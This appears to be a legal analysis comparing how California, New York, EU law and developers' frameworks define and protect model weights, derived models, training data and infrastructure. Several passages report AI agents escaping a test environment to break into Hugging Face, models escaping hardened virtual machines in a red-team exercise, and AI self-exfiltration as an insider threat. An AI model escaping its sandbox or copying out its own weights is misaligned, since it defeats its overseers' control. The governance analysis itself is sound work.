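The clause probably covers compressed copies, though this is less certain. A developer compresses a model by rounding each weight, for instance from 16 bits to 4, so one could argue that training did not produce the rounded numbers and that they therefore aren't "model weights". That reading seems too literal, because the rounded numbers still contain what the model learned. Compression also looks like one of the "material modifications" in the counting rule, so the original's total carries over to the compressed model.

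A developer's own fine-tuned versions of a frontier model are also frontier models, because their computing totals include the original model's total. Some fine-tuning leaves the original weights unchanged and saves a small file of additional weights, called an adapter. An adapter is useless without the model it modifies, but it becomes part of that model once loaded, so the safest assumption is that the clause covers it.

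Developers often keep versions of a model that have not been trained to refuse dangerous requests, because testers need to see what the model can do without safeguards. These versions fit the word "unreleased" well, since the developer has neither sold access to them nor published them. Even a company that lets anyone download its finished model may hold such a version, and the clause would apply to that version if it used enough computing power.

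Whether a saved copy of a model used enough computing to meet the threshold depends on when the developer saved it. In the first example above, the base model existed after 7×10^25 operations, and only the later reinforcement learning took the total past 10^26. Read literally, the clause covers the finished model, which has safeguards, but not the base model, which lacks them. The definition supports this reading because it covers a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and the saved base model was trained with fewer.

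A court could instead treat a checkpoint as an early state of a single model that later crossed the computing threshold. The laws apply to companies as soon as they start training a frontier model, which suggests that legislators did not mean protection to begin only when training ends. California's instruction to interpret its act liberally also supports this reading. The question is open and affects any developer that uses a large share of its computing for post-training.

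### Two earlier texts that named derived models

Legislators in California and New York had both written definitions that would have settled some of these questions. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) describes California's vetoed SB 1047 as it stood in June 2024. The bill applied to "covered models", which had to use more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also defined a "covered model derivative" as one of the following:

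- an unmodified copy of a covered model;
- a copy that someone had changed without fine-tuning it, for example by removing its safeguards or connecting it to other software;
- a copy that someone had fine-tuned with no more than 3×10^25 operations.

Under an earlier text of *SB 1047*, fine-tuning with 3×10^25 operations or more produced a new covered model, and whoever did the fine-tuning became that model's developer. A later text added the condition that the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million.

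SB 1047 would have required more than SB 53 does. Before starting to train a covered model, a developer would have had to implement protections against "unauthorized access, misuse, or unsafe post-training modification" of the model and of every derivative it controlled. SB 53 requires a developer only to describe its protections, and its clause doesn't mention access or misuse. SB 1047 would also have required a developer to report the theft of a covered model's weights within 72 hours if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, even if nobody had been hurt.

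The bill did not mention distilled models. A distilled model is not a copy of its teacher model, so it would not have counted as a derivative, and would have been covered only if it used enough computing to qualify itself.

By contrast, New York's original RAISE Act (*A. 6453*), as introduced in 2025, did not list copies and fine-tunes but counted any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too. It defined distillation as using a larger model, or its outputs, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". The version that the legislature passed that June counted a distilled model only if it had cost more than $5 million in computing.

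Both SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act paired 10^26 operations with $100 million. At that rough price, the 5×10^24 operations used to train the student in the third example would have cost $5 million, which is exactly the limit. Computing has become cheaper since, so the student would probably have fallen below the limit, while one trained with two or three times as many operations might have been covered. The original RAISE Act would thus have covered many of a leading developer's distilled models, but not the cheapest ones.

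The original New York text also had a broader security duty, which required developers to describe and implement "administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" for frontier models within their control, to reduce the risk of unauthorised access or misuse leading to critical harm. "Physical" would have covered the buildings and machines that hold a model, and "misuse" could have covered someone running it with a stolen password. The introduced bill also passed the developer's duties to a buyer who acquired full rights to a model.

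As in SB 1047, weight theft counted as an incident even if no one was injured, provided that it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". If an unknown intruder made a complete copy of a dangerous unreleased model and disappeared, that would be fairly good evidence of increased risk, although the developer could argue that the theft proves nothing about the thief's plans. The developer would have had 72 hours to report it.

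In 2026, New York repealed this text before it took effect and replaced it with definitions that closely follow California's. The new version dropped distilled models, the wider security duty and the earlier trigger for reporting theft. It also dropped the $100 million cost condition, so it now covers some models that cost less to train. For example, a training run that uses 1.2×10^26 operations but costs $60 million now produces a frontier model, which it would not have under either earlier text.

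Public explanations for these changes are general. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and that smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. That is a reason to cover more derived models, yet SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, kept a computing threshold and has no provision for derivatives. Between the veto and the signing, an expert group that Newsom had convened recommended an approach based on transparency, which helps explain why SB 53 requires developers to describe their security but doesn't prescribe it. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom should have signed the first.

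New York Governor Kathy Hochul presented the revised act as creating a common benchmark with California. Reason Foundation makes a reasonable case for consistency, arguing that developers would struggle to comply if five or ten more states wrote their own definitions. But consistency did not require New York to drop distilled models, since it could have matched California's main definition and kept an additional category. Neither governor gave a specific reason for leaving derived models out.

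### The European threshold

The EU AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations in total, which makes it subject to the cybersecurity duty in Article 55. The model with 8×10^25 operations, which falls outside the state laws, is therefore above the EU threshold. Many of the Claude models below 10^26 would be too, although Anthropic has not said how many of them exceed 10^25.

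Passing the European threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk, so a provider can argue that its model does not pose that risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on grounds such as its capabilities or number of users, and can change the threshold without new legislation. Officials in California, New York and Illinois have no comparable power to cover a dangerous model that falls below their computing thresholds.

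Under the act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, computing used to generate synthetic training data counts toward a model's total. A student's total therefore includes the computing used to produce its teacher's answers, but doesn't automatically include the computing used to train the teacher. The student in the third example would reach about 6×10^24 operations, which is below even the European threshold, so it would be covered only if the Commission designated it.

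| Version of a covered model | Current state laws | SB 1047 (vetoed) | RAISE Act as first passed | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact copy | Covered | Covered by name | Covered as the same model | Covered |
| Compressed copy | Probably covered | Covered as a modified copy | Probably covered | Probably covered |
| Developer's own fine-tune | Covered | Covered by name | Probably covered | Covered |
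| Base model saved before the threshold | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Covered as part of the same model |
| Small distilled model | Probably not covered | Not named | Covered if it cost over $5 million | Covered if its own total exceeds 10^25 or the Commission designates it |

The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models largely settle whether checkpoints count as separate models. They treat everything a provider does to a model after its main pre-training run starts as part of that model's lifecycle. A base model and the provider's later fine-tunes therefore count as one model, and the provider cannot treat an early checkpoint as a separate model that never reached the threshold.

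The guidelines have a different rule for companies that modify someone else's model. As a general indication, such a company becomes a provider if its changes use more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For example, if the original took 6×10^25 operations, a company that adds 3×10^25 becomes the provider of a new model with systemic risk and must secure it, but one that adds 10^25 does not. A company that doesn't know the original total can compare its changes with a third of the legal threshold instead, or about 3.3×10^24 operations.

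Most fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of the computing used to train the original model, so few companies will meet this test. Someone who downloads a powerful open-weight model and removes its safeguards with a few hours of training would not ordinarily become its provider, and would have no duty under Article 55 to protect the result from theft.

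## What companies' own published frameworks promise to protect

California requires a large frontier developer to comply with the framework it publishes, and New York and Illinois will too once their laws take effect. A company whose framework lists more assets than the statutes name may therefore have a legal duty to protect the additional assets, at least until it changes the list.

Companies published these frameworks before any law required them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have adopted a framework. Some companies now have both a voluntary policy and a separate legal document, and the state can enforce promises in the legal document much more easily.

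### How a promise becomes a legal duty

OpenAI is the clearest example because it wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, released in May 2026, specifically for the new laws. The company identifies the document as its frontier AI framework under the California act and lists "model weights, training data, and customer data" among the critical assets that its security program protects. The act names only unreleased weights.

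Under the text of the act archived by AGORA, the state can penalise a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". If OpenAI let every employee and contractor open its training data, the attorney general would only have to show that OpenAI had promised to guard the data against unauthorised access and had not done so. The attorney general would not have to argue that the act itself protects training data.

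OpenAI could reply that the act defines a framework as protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A leak of customer records is not a catastrophic risk under the act, so the sentence about customer data might not legally be part of the framework, even though it is in the same document. The state could answer that OpenAI chose to call the whole document its framework. The state's case seems stronger for training data than for customer data, because tampering with training data could produce a dangerous model.

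OpenAI's wording also gives it some protection, because a program "structured to protect" its critical assets can still fail. Its promises about unreleased weights are more specific. For example, it promises to encrypt them, which a court could check. OpenAI's promises are therefore vaguest where they go beyond the statute.

California also forbids any frontier developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. This could include statements outside the framework, such as in a voluntary policy or a blog post. The rule exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, so a company that honestly announced a security plan and later dropped it would probably not have broken it. The exemption does not apply to the duty to comply with the framework.

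### Changing, redacting and checking the text

A developer can remove most of the assets it has voluntarily added to its framework. If OpenAI decided that listing training data exposed it to too much legal risk, for example, it could delete the words and publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The act does not require a good justification or anyone's approval. It does require every framework to address unreleased weights, so a company can weaken that part but cannot remove it.

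An amendment would probably not excuse an earlier breach. But companies have 30 days after a change to publish it, so a company could operate under a weaker framework for almost a month before the public saw it.

Developers may also redact what they need to in order to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the redacted text for five years. The act requires compliance with the whole framework, so a redacted promise should still be binding, though outsiders couldn't tell if it were broken. A company can also write in general terms that leave nothing to redact, as in OpenAI's two-page chapter on security.

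Someone also has to discover that a developer has broken its promise. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The objection is especially strong for security promises, because a customer can't see whether two people approved each access to a weight file.

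Whistleblowers are probably the best of these sources. The employees the act protects can report suspected violations of it to the attorney general, as well as dangers to the public. A company that breaks its framework violates the act, so a security engineer could report that the company had stopped encrypting its weights. Illinois's audits will add a more regular check, but only from 2028.

### What OpenAI lists

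OpenAI promises to protect unreleased weights with encryption, continuous monitoring and access controls, such as approval by more than one person. The same entry covers the "physical security of hosting infrastructure" through access controls and inspections. This commitment goes beyond the state laws, although it appears to cover only the places that host weights.

OpenAI also gives only authorised staff "interface access" to unreleased parameters, limits how fast they can use it and monitors them. This promise probably covers protection against someone running an unreleased model with a stolen password, which the statutory clause leaves out. OpenAI also describes its security as maintaining the "availability" of critical assets, which would include protecting them from destruction.

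OpenAI's document applies both to models that the EU treats as posing systemic risk and to frontier models under the California act. It should therefore cover models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, which the state laws leave out. Its coverage of unreleased models is less certain, because OpenAI applies its risk assessment and mitigation processes to models it has "deployed externally" and only sometimes to models it uses internally. If that limit also applied to security, it would exclude many unreleased models. The limit probably belongs only to the separate chapter on assessing risk, since the security chapter mentions unreleased weights.

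OpenAI does not list source code, research findings or credentials. It calls its list of security measures "non-exhaustive", but an attorney general would struggle to enforce a promise about an asset the company never mentioned.

### What Anthropic lists

Shortly before California's act took effect, Anthropic published a separate legal document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and said its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. In the announcement, Anthropic said the legal framework covers "how we protect model weights" and mentioned no other asset.

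Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in its July version, has a wider scope. It discusses catastrophic harm from the theft of weights and from "unauthorized access to or modification of models", which would include misuse by someone who didn't copy the model. But this wording is in the company's recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following on its own.

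Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by insiders (human or AI), and training processes or data that conflict with the document setting out its models' intended values. This would help detect tampering with training data, which the statutory clause on weights covers poorly. Some of these plans come from a public roadmap whose goals Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments".

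The policy mentions training methods mainly as information Anthropic may redact from its published risk reports. The company clearly considers them valuable, but it doesn't present their theft as one of the catastrophic risks the policy addresses.

### What Google DeepMind lists

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its security measures as those meant to prevent "the exfiltration or unauthorized modification of model weights". The state laws name almost the same two harms. The framework's definition isn't limited to unreleased models, so there is no question of whether a model already on sale still counts.

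Google DeepMind also assesses "various checkpoints or versions of a model", as appropriate. These could include a base model saved before it reached the state laws' computing threshold. Google DeepMind recommends specific security levels once a model reaches certain dangerous capabilities, such as helping with a biological weapon, regardless of how much computing was used to train it. If a model hasn't reached those capabilities, the company protects its weights as it considers appropriate.

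Even above them, Google DeepMind can proceed without the recommended security level if it "otherwise" judges its security adequate, for example because it matches what other developers apply to similar models. If the whole industry protected its weights badly, the company could do the same and still follow its framework. It can also decide that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. An attorney general would find it hard to prove a breach because the promise depends so much on the company's own judgement.

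The framework's overview does not mention any statute. It is binding under California's act only if Google uses it as its frontier AI framework.

| Asset | OpenAI, legal framework | Anthropic, voluntary policy | Google DeepMind, framework |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | "Unreleased model weights" | "Theft of model weights" | "Exfiltration or unauthorized modification" |
| Checkpoints and derived models | No separate entry | "Stolen or modified model weights" | "Various checkpoints or versions" |
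| Infrastructure | "Hosting infrastructure" | Logs of "critical AI-development activities" | Tests of Google's "security infrastructure" |
| Algorithmic secrets | Not listed | "Training methodologies", as a reason to redact reports | Outside the stated purpose |
| Training data | "Training data" | Checks for data that conflicts with the model's intended values | Outside the stated purpose |
| User data | "Customer data" | Not among the assets it discusses | Outside the stated purpose |
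| Credentials | Not listed; "multi-factor authentication" is a control | Not listed as an asset | "Identity and access management" is a control |

All three companies also have general security policies, so an asset missing from the table may still be protected. Google DeepMind notes that other security considerations may lead it to do more than its framework specifies. But the duty to comply doesn't cover policies outside the framework.

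### Meta and xAI

Frameworks also vary in how much they commit a company to do. Seven experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which gave Meta's safety framework a C- and xAI's a D. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-. The institute credited Meta with describing threats in more detail, but recommended that the company set up a way to audit its framework. It found that xAI had no procedure linking a breach of its risk thresholds to its deployment decisions.

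These grades cover risk management as a whole, so they are only indirect evidence about security. But the finding on xAI shows a weakness in enforcing companies' own promises. California could fine xAI for ignoring a procedure in its framework, but not for failing to follow one it never adopted. The state might argue that the framework fails to address a subject the act requires. That argument is harder to make when the act asks only for the company's "approach".

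### How the promises have changed

Anthropic published its broadest list of assets in October 2024, more than a year before California's act took effect. On its policy updates page, it described plans to restrict employees' access to "training techniques and hyperparameters" (hyperparameters are the settings that control a training run), monitor access to "high value IP", check the origin of its software and sweep its offices for listening devices. These plans covered algorithmic secrets and a good deal of infrastructure, but Anthropic called the descriptions non-binding.

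Later revisions to Anthropic's framework changed which attackers the company promised to resist, and how firmly, more than which assets it protected. Its security standard at the time, ASL-3, originally excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. In May 2025, Anthropic extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and called the change minor. The standard still covered model weights, but no longer promised to protect them from some of the people best placed to steal them.

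In an older version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic promised to protect its weights against "corporate espionage teams". The post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that these include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which run large cloud services. If so, Anthropic would have to protect copies of its weights from the owners of the machines that hold them. Anthropic could answer that a cloud company's staff are sophisticated insiders, whom the promise excludes. The wording supports both readings, and a court would have the same difficulty interpreting similar wording in a legal framework.

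Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The new version separated what Anthropic would do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace.

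The Future of Life Institute's reviewers described a "moving goalpost" across several leading companies and recommended that Anthropic reverse the change. They were mainly concerned that promises to pause development had been weakened, but the same reasoning applies to security. A promise to protect weights against the strongest attackers only if competitors do the same is much weaker than an unconditional one.

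When Anthropic announced its legal framework, it argued that California's act would stop companies from abandoning their commitments "quietly". That is about right for promises in the legal framework, because the company must publish and justify any material change. But the act doesn't stop a company from abandoning those promises openly, and it doesn't apply to voluntary policies. In 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic may have dropped one of its earliest promises. Anthropic's page of updates did not highlight the change, though a marked-up copy linked from that page discussed it.

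According to the review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, Google DeepMind's April 2026 update raised the security standard for models that people could misuse, adding measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The review welcomes this but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability. The update improves protection for model weights but doesn't add to the list of protected assets.

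OpenAI has been extending its security work to the systems where it trains and tests models, mostly outside its legal framework. Its main voluntary policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, required safeguards during development only for models with the most dangerous level of capabilities. In August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting this policy. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI explained that its models were approaching or reaching the policy's critical thresholds. It also planned to introduce security safeguards earlier in development.

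OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, a blog post published in October, explains how the company protects this infrastructure in much more detail than its legal framework does. It describes offline environments for training and testing, and an exercise in which OpenAI used its strongest models to attack them. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines and reach the internet. The post is not part of the framework, so if OpenAI stopped using the offline environments, the state could not treat that alone as a breach unless the company had added them to the framework.

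Companies could also promise in their frameworks to report theft earlier. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that the law should treat any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident, even if no one is injured. A developer could adopt that standard in its own framework without waiting for a new law. OpenAI's framework commits the company only to analysing whether it must report an incident or whether contacting someone outside the company is "advisable".

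### Enforcement so far

No regulator is known to have penalised a developer for breaking a security promise in its framework. Of the three state laws, only California's is in force.

Two months before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stated in its legal framework that "model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that its models run in isolated environments with limited outgoing connections. Its agents then got out of a test environment anyway. The attack might have been a test case for the framework, but California's lawsuit reportedly relies on older laws instead.

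A claim based on the framework would have been harder than it first appears. OpenAI promised to use a sandbox "by default", which allows exceptions, and it did not promise that no model would ever escape. The state would need evidence that the company had failed to apply the restrictions it described. Even then, it could recover only the act's small fine, whereas the older laws offer wider remedies.

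## The EU duty to protect the model and its physical infrastructure

The EU AI Act requires a provider to protect its model, whereas the state laws mostly require a developer to describe its protections. Because the EU duty comes from the law itself, a provider cannot remove it the way a company can remove assets it added to its own framework. Article 55 of the Act imposes the duty in one sentence, Recital 115 suggests what a provider might secure, and the EU Code of Practice sets out detailed measures. The Code is the most specific of the three, but it leaves out some assets that the recital names.

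### The wording of Article 55

Article 55(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and "the physical infrastructure of the model". A provider is, roughly, a company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations.

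The article does not use the word "unreleased", so it covers a model already available through a chatbot as clearly as one about to launch. Under Recital 114, the duty applies whether a company sells the model on its own or inside another product. "The model" is also broader than "model weights". A working model needs software that arranges the weights into a network, and someone who altered that software could change the model's behaviour without changing the weights. Cybersecurity also ordinarily includes protection against unauthorised use and destruction, which the state clause omits.

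EU law is less clear about models that a company never sells. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. Once a company sells a model, the Commission treats its development as part of the same lifecycle, so a company planning a launch would be unwise to leave the model unprotected until then. But a company that kept its strongest model for internal research could argue that the duty never began. The state laws cover that model better, if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations.

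The rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Article 111 of the Act gives providers of models that were already on the market until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### Recital 115 and the weight of a recital

Recital 115 of the EU AI Act, one of the numbered paragraphs that explain the reasons for the Act's articles, suggests that providers could protect a model by "securing model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets". It lists the threats they should consider: accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, circumvention of safety measures, cyberattacks, unauthorised access and theft.

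In *Nilsson* (1998), the EU's Court of Justice held that a law's preamble, which contains its recitals, has no binding legal force and that nobody can rely on it to depart from the articles. Courts do use recitals to interpret unclear articles, and "adequate" is unclear. Recital 115 is therefore good evidence that legislators considered algorithms and data sets relevant to adequate protection, but the Commission could not fine a provider merely because its security plan omitted algorithms.

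The recital's wording is also weak. Under it, securing the four assets "could" help, and providers should protect physical infrastructure only "if appropriate". Article 55 does not include that qualification, so a provider cannot use the recital to justify leaving its infrastructure unprotected.

A harder problem is that the recital treats algorithms and data sets as means of protecting the model. If a thief copies only a document describing an unpublished training method, the provider's weights are safe and its servers still work, so it is difficult to say that the provider failed to protect "the model". The Commission could answer that the thief might use the method to build an equally dangerous model. That is a reasonable policy argument, but it stretches the article, which is about protecting a particular model, not preventing others from building a similar one.

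### The Code's security measures

The Commission appointed independent experts to write the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which companies may follow to demonstrate compliance. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the work on its Safety and Security Chapter. One of them, Zacherl (2025), reproduces the final text on an unofficial website, *Code of Practice*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

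Commitment 6 repeats Article 55 almost word for word, but limits the purpose of the protection. Signatories must keep the systemic risks from "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft" at an acceptable level. The main risks the Code covers are help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large cyberattacks and mass manipulation. A leak of customer records would rarely contribute to any of these, so the commitment mostly doesn't cover user data.

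Appendix 4 lists security objectives and gives a default measure for each. A signatory may replace a default measure, for instance because its systems work differently, but the replacement must achieve the same objective. A signatory may also phase in measures as its models become more capable. Even with this flexibility, the requirements are much firmer than those in the state laws.

Signatories must prevent unauthorised access to their company networks, using strong passwords, a second login factor and tight control over accounts. They must also filter suspicious emails, restrict removable drives and install software updates. A separate part of the appendix requires tools that detect intruders on "all networks and devices". These measures protect everything on the network, including source code and research notes, but only to the standard of good office security.

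**Stored weights.** The Code sets six objectives for "unreleased model parameters", with these default measures:

- a secure internal registry of every device and location that holds a copy;
- access controls, with an alert if someone copies parameters to a device the company does not manage;
- encryption in storage and in transit, with the keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip designed to resist tampering;
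- decryption only for legitimate use, and only into memory that does not keep its contents;
- "confidential computing" where appropriate, which uses special hardware to shield the parameters even from other software on the machine running the model;
- restricted entry to data centres and other sensitive workplaces, with regular inspections for unauthorised people or devices.

The Code's glossary settles several questions about derived models that the state laws leave open. A single "model" can have many versions, including fine-tuned versions and versions without safeguards, and the risk-management duties cover those that matter for systemic risk. A developer must therefore protect the more dangerous version it uses for testing as well as the finished product.

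The Code is weaker on tampering with stored weights. Its objectives concern copying and access, and none requires a company to check that stored weights are unchanged. Preventing unauthorised access usually prevents tampering too, but it does little against someone with permission to open the weights. The state clause, by contrast, names "modification".

**Interfaces to the weights.** Software has to read the weights to run a model, so an attacker who controls that software may be able to extract them. Signatories must authorise only the people and programs that need access, review that access at least every six months and check the software for vulnerabilities. They must also limit how much data an interface can send out. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which would take about three years to copy at 10 kilobytes a second.

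These measures also reduce the risk from "compromised accounts", and Commitment 6 covers unauthorised access as well as theft. Unlike the state clause on weights, the Code therefore covers a case where someone uses an employee's stolen password to run an unreleased model.

To guard against insider threats, signatories must run background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased parameters or to the systems that control that access. The Code's glossary includes AI models among possible insiders, along with disgruntled employees and industrial spies. Signatories must also isolate models in sandboxes to reduce the risk of self-exfiltration, in which a model copies out its own weights. The Code covers self-exfiltration explicitly, while it is unclear whether the state laws cover it.

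**Training data.** Signatories must check training data for signs of tampering, to reduce the risk of sabotage. The Code lists this measure under insider threats, but an outsider could also plant malicious documents on public websites that a developer later scrapes. Checking the data should catch some tampering by either group. The Code has no objective to keep training data secret.

None of the objectives specifically requires a company to keep its model or data centre running. An attack that only took a service offline would fall outside the three dangers in Commitment 6, though it could still raise the question of whether the company's cybersecurity was adequate under Article 55.

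### Rented data centres

The Act does not define "physical infrastructure". The most natural reading covers the machines that train, store and run a model, and the buildings that contain them. The Code's only physical security objective is a little narrower, covering only systems "hosting model parameters". That includes a training cluster, which holds parameters throughout a run, but not a server that contains only research documents.

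Many developers rent this infrastructure. Article 55 refers to the infrastructure "of the model" rather than infrastructure the provider owns, so the duty should still cover a rented data centre. The duty falls on the provider. A cloud company does not become a model's provider merely by hosting it, and Article 55 gives the cloud company no obligation of its own.

In practice, a provider has to secure a rented building through a contract, which might require the owner to restrict entry, vet technicians and allow inspections. The Code's registry covers "all devices and locations", including rented ones. Its background checks extend to contractors who could reach the parameters, arguably including some of the owner's staff. A provider that cannot arrange such checks could rely more on confidential computing, so that it has to trust fewer of the owner's employees. If the owner broke the contract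 and a thief got in, the Commission could act under Article 55 only against the provider, which would then have to bring its own claim against the owner.

### Algorithms and research findings

Recital 115 mentions algorithms alongside weights, but Appendix 4 sets no separate objective for algorithms, source code or research findings. For example, the Code does not require a company to run a background check on a researcher who knows how the company trains its best model but has no access to the weights or the systems that guard them. It also does not require the company to keep a registry of the documents that describe the training method or to encrypt them. Only the general network protections apply to those documents.

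One sign of wider coverage remains in the glossary, which defines the exfiltration of model weights as access to or transfer of "weights or associated assets" from secure storage, by the model itself or an unauthorised actor. The final text does not explain what an associated asset is.

The glossary matters mainly for reporting. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, "including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights", within five days of learning that their model was involved. Under the glossary, the theft of a training method might count as an exfiltration of weights, even if no weights were taken.

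The rule also applies when no one is injured. In the earlier example of an intruder who spends a month copying a model's weights out of a developer's network, the state laws would not require a report until someone died or was hurt, but a signatory to the Code would apparently have five days to report the theft. A company could object that the reporting rule applies where the "involvement" of the model led to the breach, and here a person broke in and the model did nothing. That objection is weak because the glossary refers to an "unauthorised actor", so the drafters evidently had thefts by people in mind. A more serious objection is that the Act's own definition of a serious incident lists harms such as death, disrupted infrastructure and damaged property, but not theft, and the Code gives priority to the Act's definitions.

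### How "associated assets" disappeared

The term comes from earlier drafts, which covered much more. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, would have required signatories to protect unreleased weights and "associated assets such as unreleased algorithmic insights". Most of its detailed measures concerned weights, but it would have required background checks for people with access to associated assets, including the researcher in the example above. It also would have applied the security measures to those assets from before training began.

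The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, March 2025) also covered associated assets in its security commitment. It defined these as any information critical to training the model, such as algorithmic insights, training data and training code. The final version, published that July, dropped the category from the commitment.

| Asset | Recital 115 | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
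| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unreleased weights | Named | Named | Named | Several objectives |
| Training methods | "Algorithms" | "Unreleased algorithmic insights" | "Algorithmic insights" | No separate objective |
| Training data | "Data sets" | Not named | Named | Checks for tampering |
| Training code | Not named | Not named | Named | No separate objective |

In *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, a group of model providers had objected to the broader wording, arguing that "algorithmic insights" was an unclear concept. They wanted the drafters to delete the measures on stored weights and interfaces because, they said, existing law already protected intellectual property. Google's German subsidiary sent the paper to a federal ministry in February 2025, according to an entry in the German parliament's lobby register, *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle*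 (2025).

The argument from intellectual property law is not convincing. A company can sue a thief under that law, but a lawsuit cannot retrieve every copy of a dangerous model. The public also has an interest in preventing the theft, even if the company would accept the loss.

Several of the paper's narrower complaints match changes in the final text. The providers objected to the term "non-controlled devices", to storing weights on dedicated machines and to requiring confidential computing "once available and practical". The final Code refers to "unmanaged devices", has no rule about dedicated machines and requires confidential computing "as appropriate". It still keeps most of the measures the providers wanted deleted.

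This resemblance does not prove that the paper caused the change. The drafters received 336 responses to the second draft, and their next version kept algorithmic insights and added two more examples. Microsoft's comments also suggest that industry pressure alone does not explain the change. In *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, the company asked for security measures that reflected the different risks of the "covered assets" rather than for their removal. Its later paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, proposed merging the security commitment with others but did not object to associated assets.

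Simplification may be a better explanation. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* quotes an industry association saying that the drafters had streamlined the safety and security measures. The final commitment also follows Article 55 much more closely than the drafts did. Companies had repeatedly complained that the Code went beyond the Act, and replacing a list of assets with the article's own words, "models" and "physical infrastructure", would have answered them. If that was the reason, the drafters gave up coverage that Recital 115 could have supported. According to IAPP, some members of the European Parliament objected that the Commission had not consulted Parliament about significant late changes, while most providers had reportedly received the full final draft.

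### When protection ends

A signatory must protect a model until it publishes the parameters for download or securely deletes them. Withdrawing an old model from sale does not end this duty, because a thief could still run a stored copy. The rule helps to explain "unreleased", which the Code uses but does not define. A model available only through an online service has no downloadable parameters, so the signatory must keep protecting it after launch. The state laws probably have the same effect, but a developer covered by them can still argue otherwise.

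The Code also exempts signatories from Commitment 6 for any model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. This makes sense as a rule about theft, because a criminal has little reason to steal a model when a better one is free, and the theft would add little to the danger the public already faces.

Suppose a company launches an online model in October that is stronger than any open-weight model, and publishes its weights on 4 November. Other companies cannot rely on the model for the exemption until then, because nobody can download it earlier.

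A closed model that outperforms the newly opened one stays protected. But an older commercial model that had outperformed every open-weight model until then becomes exempt if it performs worse than the new one at everything, even if its owner still sells it and has never published the weights. The owner would have had to encrypt those weights on 3 November, but that commitment would end a day later because a competitor published the new model's weights.

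Many comparisons will be less clear because a model can be better at one task and worse at another. For example, if the open model's developer removed material about cyberattacks from its training data, a closed model might be better at hacking but worse at everything else. The closed model would rank lower overall, but a thief who wanted to attack computer networks would still have good reason to steal it.

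The Code does not specify how to compare models for this purpose. Elsewhere, when it lets companies treat a model as no riskier than an existing one, it requires benchmark tests of both general and dangerous capabilities, and a safety margin for uncertainty. The same approach would make sense here. Since Commitment 6 is about systemic risk, a model should count as inferior only if it is weaker in every capability that contributes to that risk. However, the text gives some support to using an overall ranking instead, because it refers simply to "the model's capabilities".

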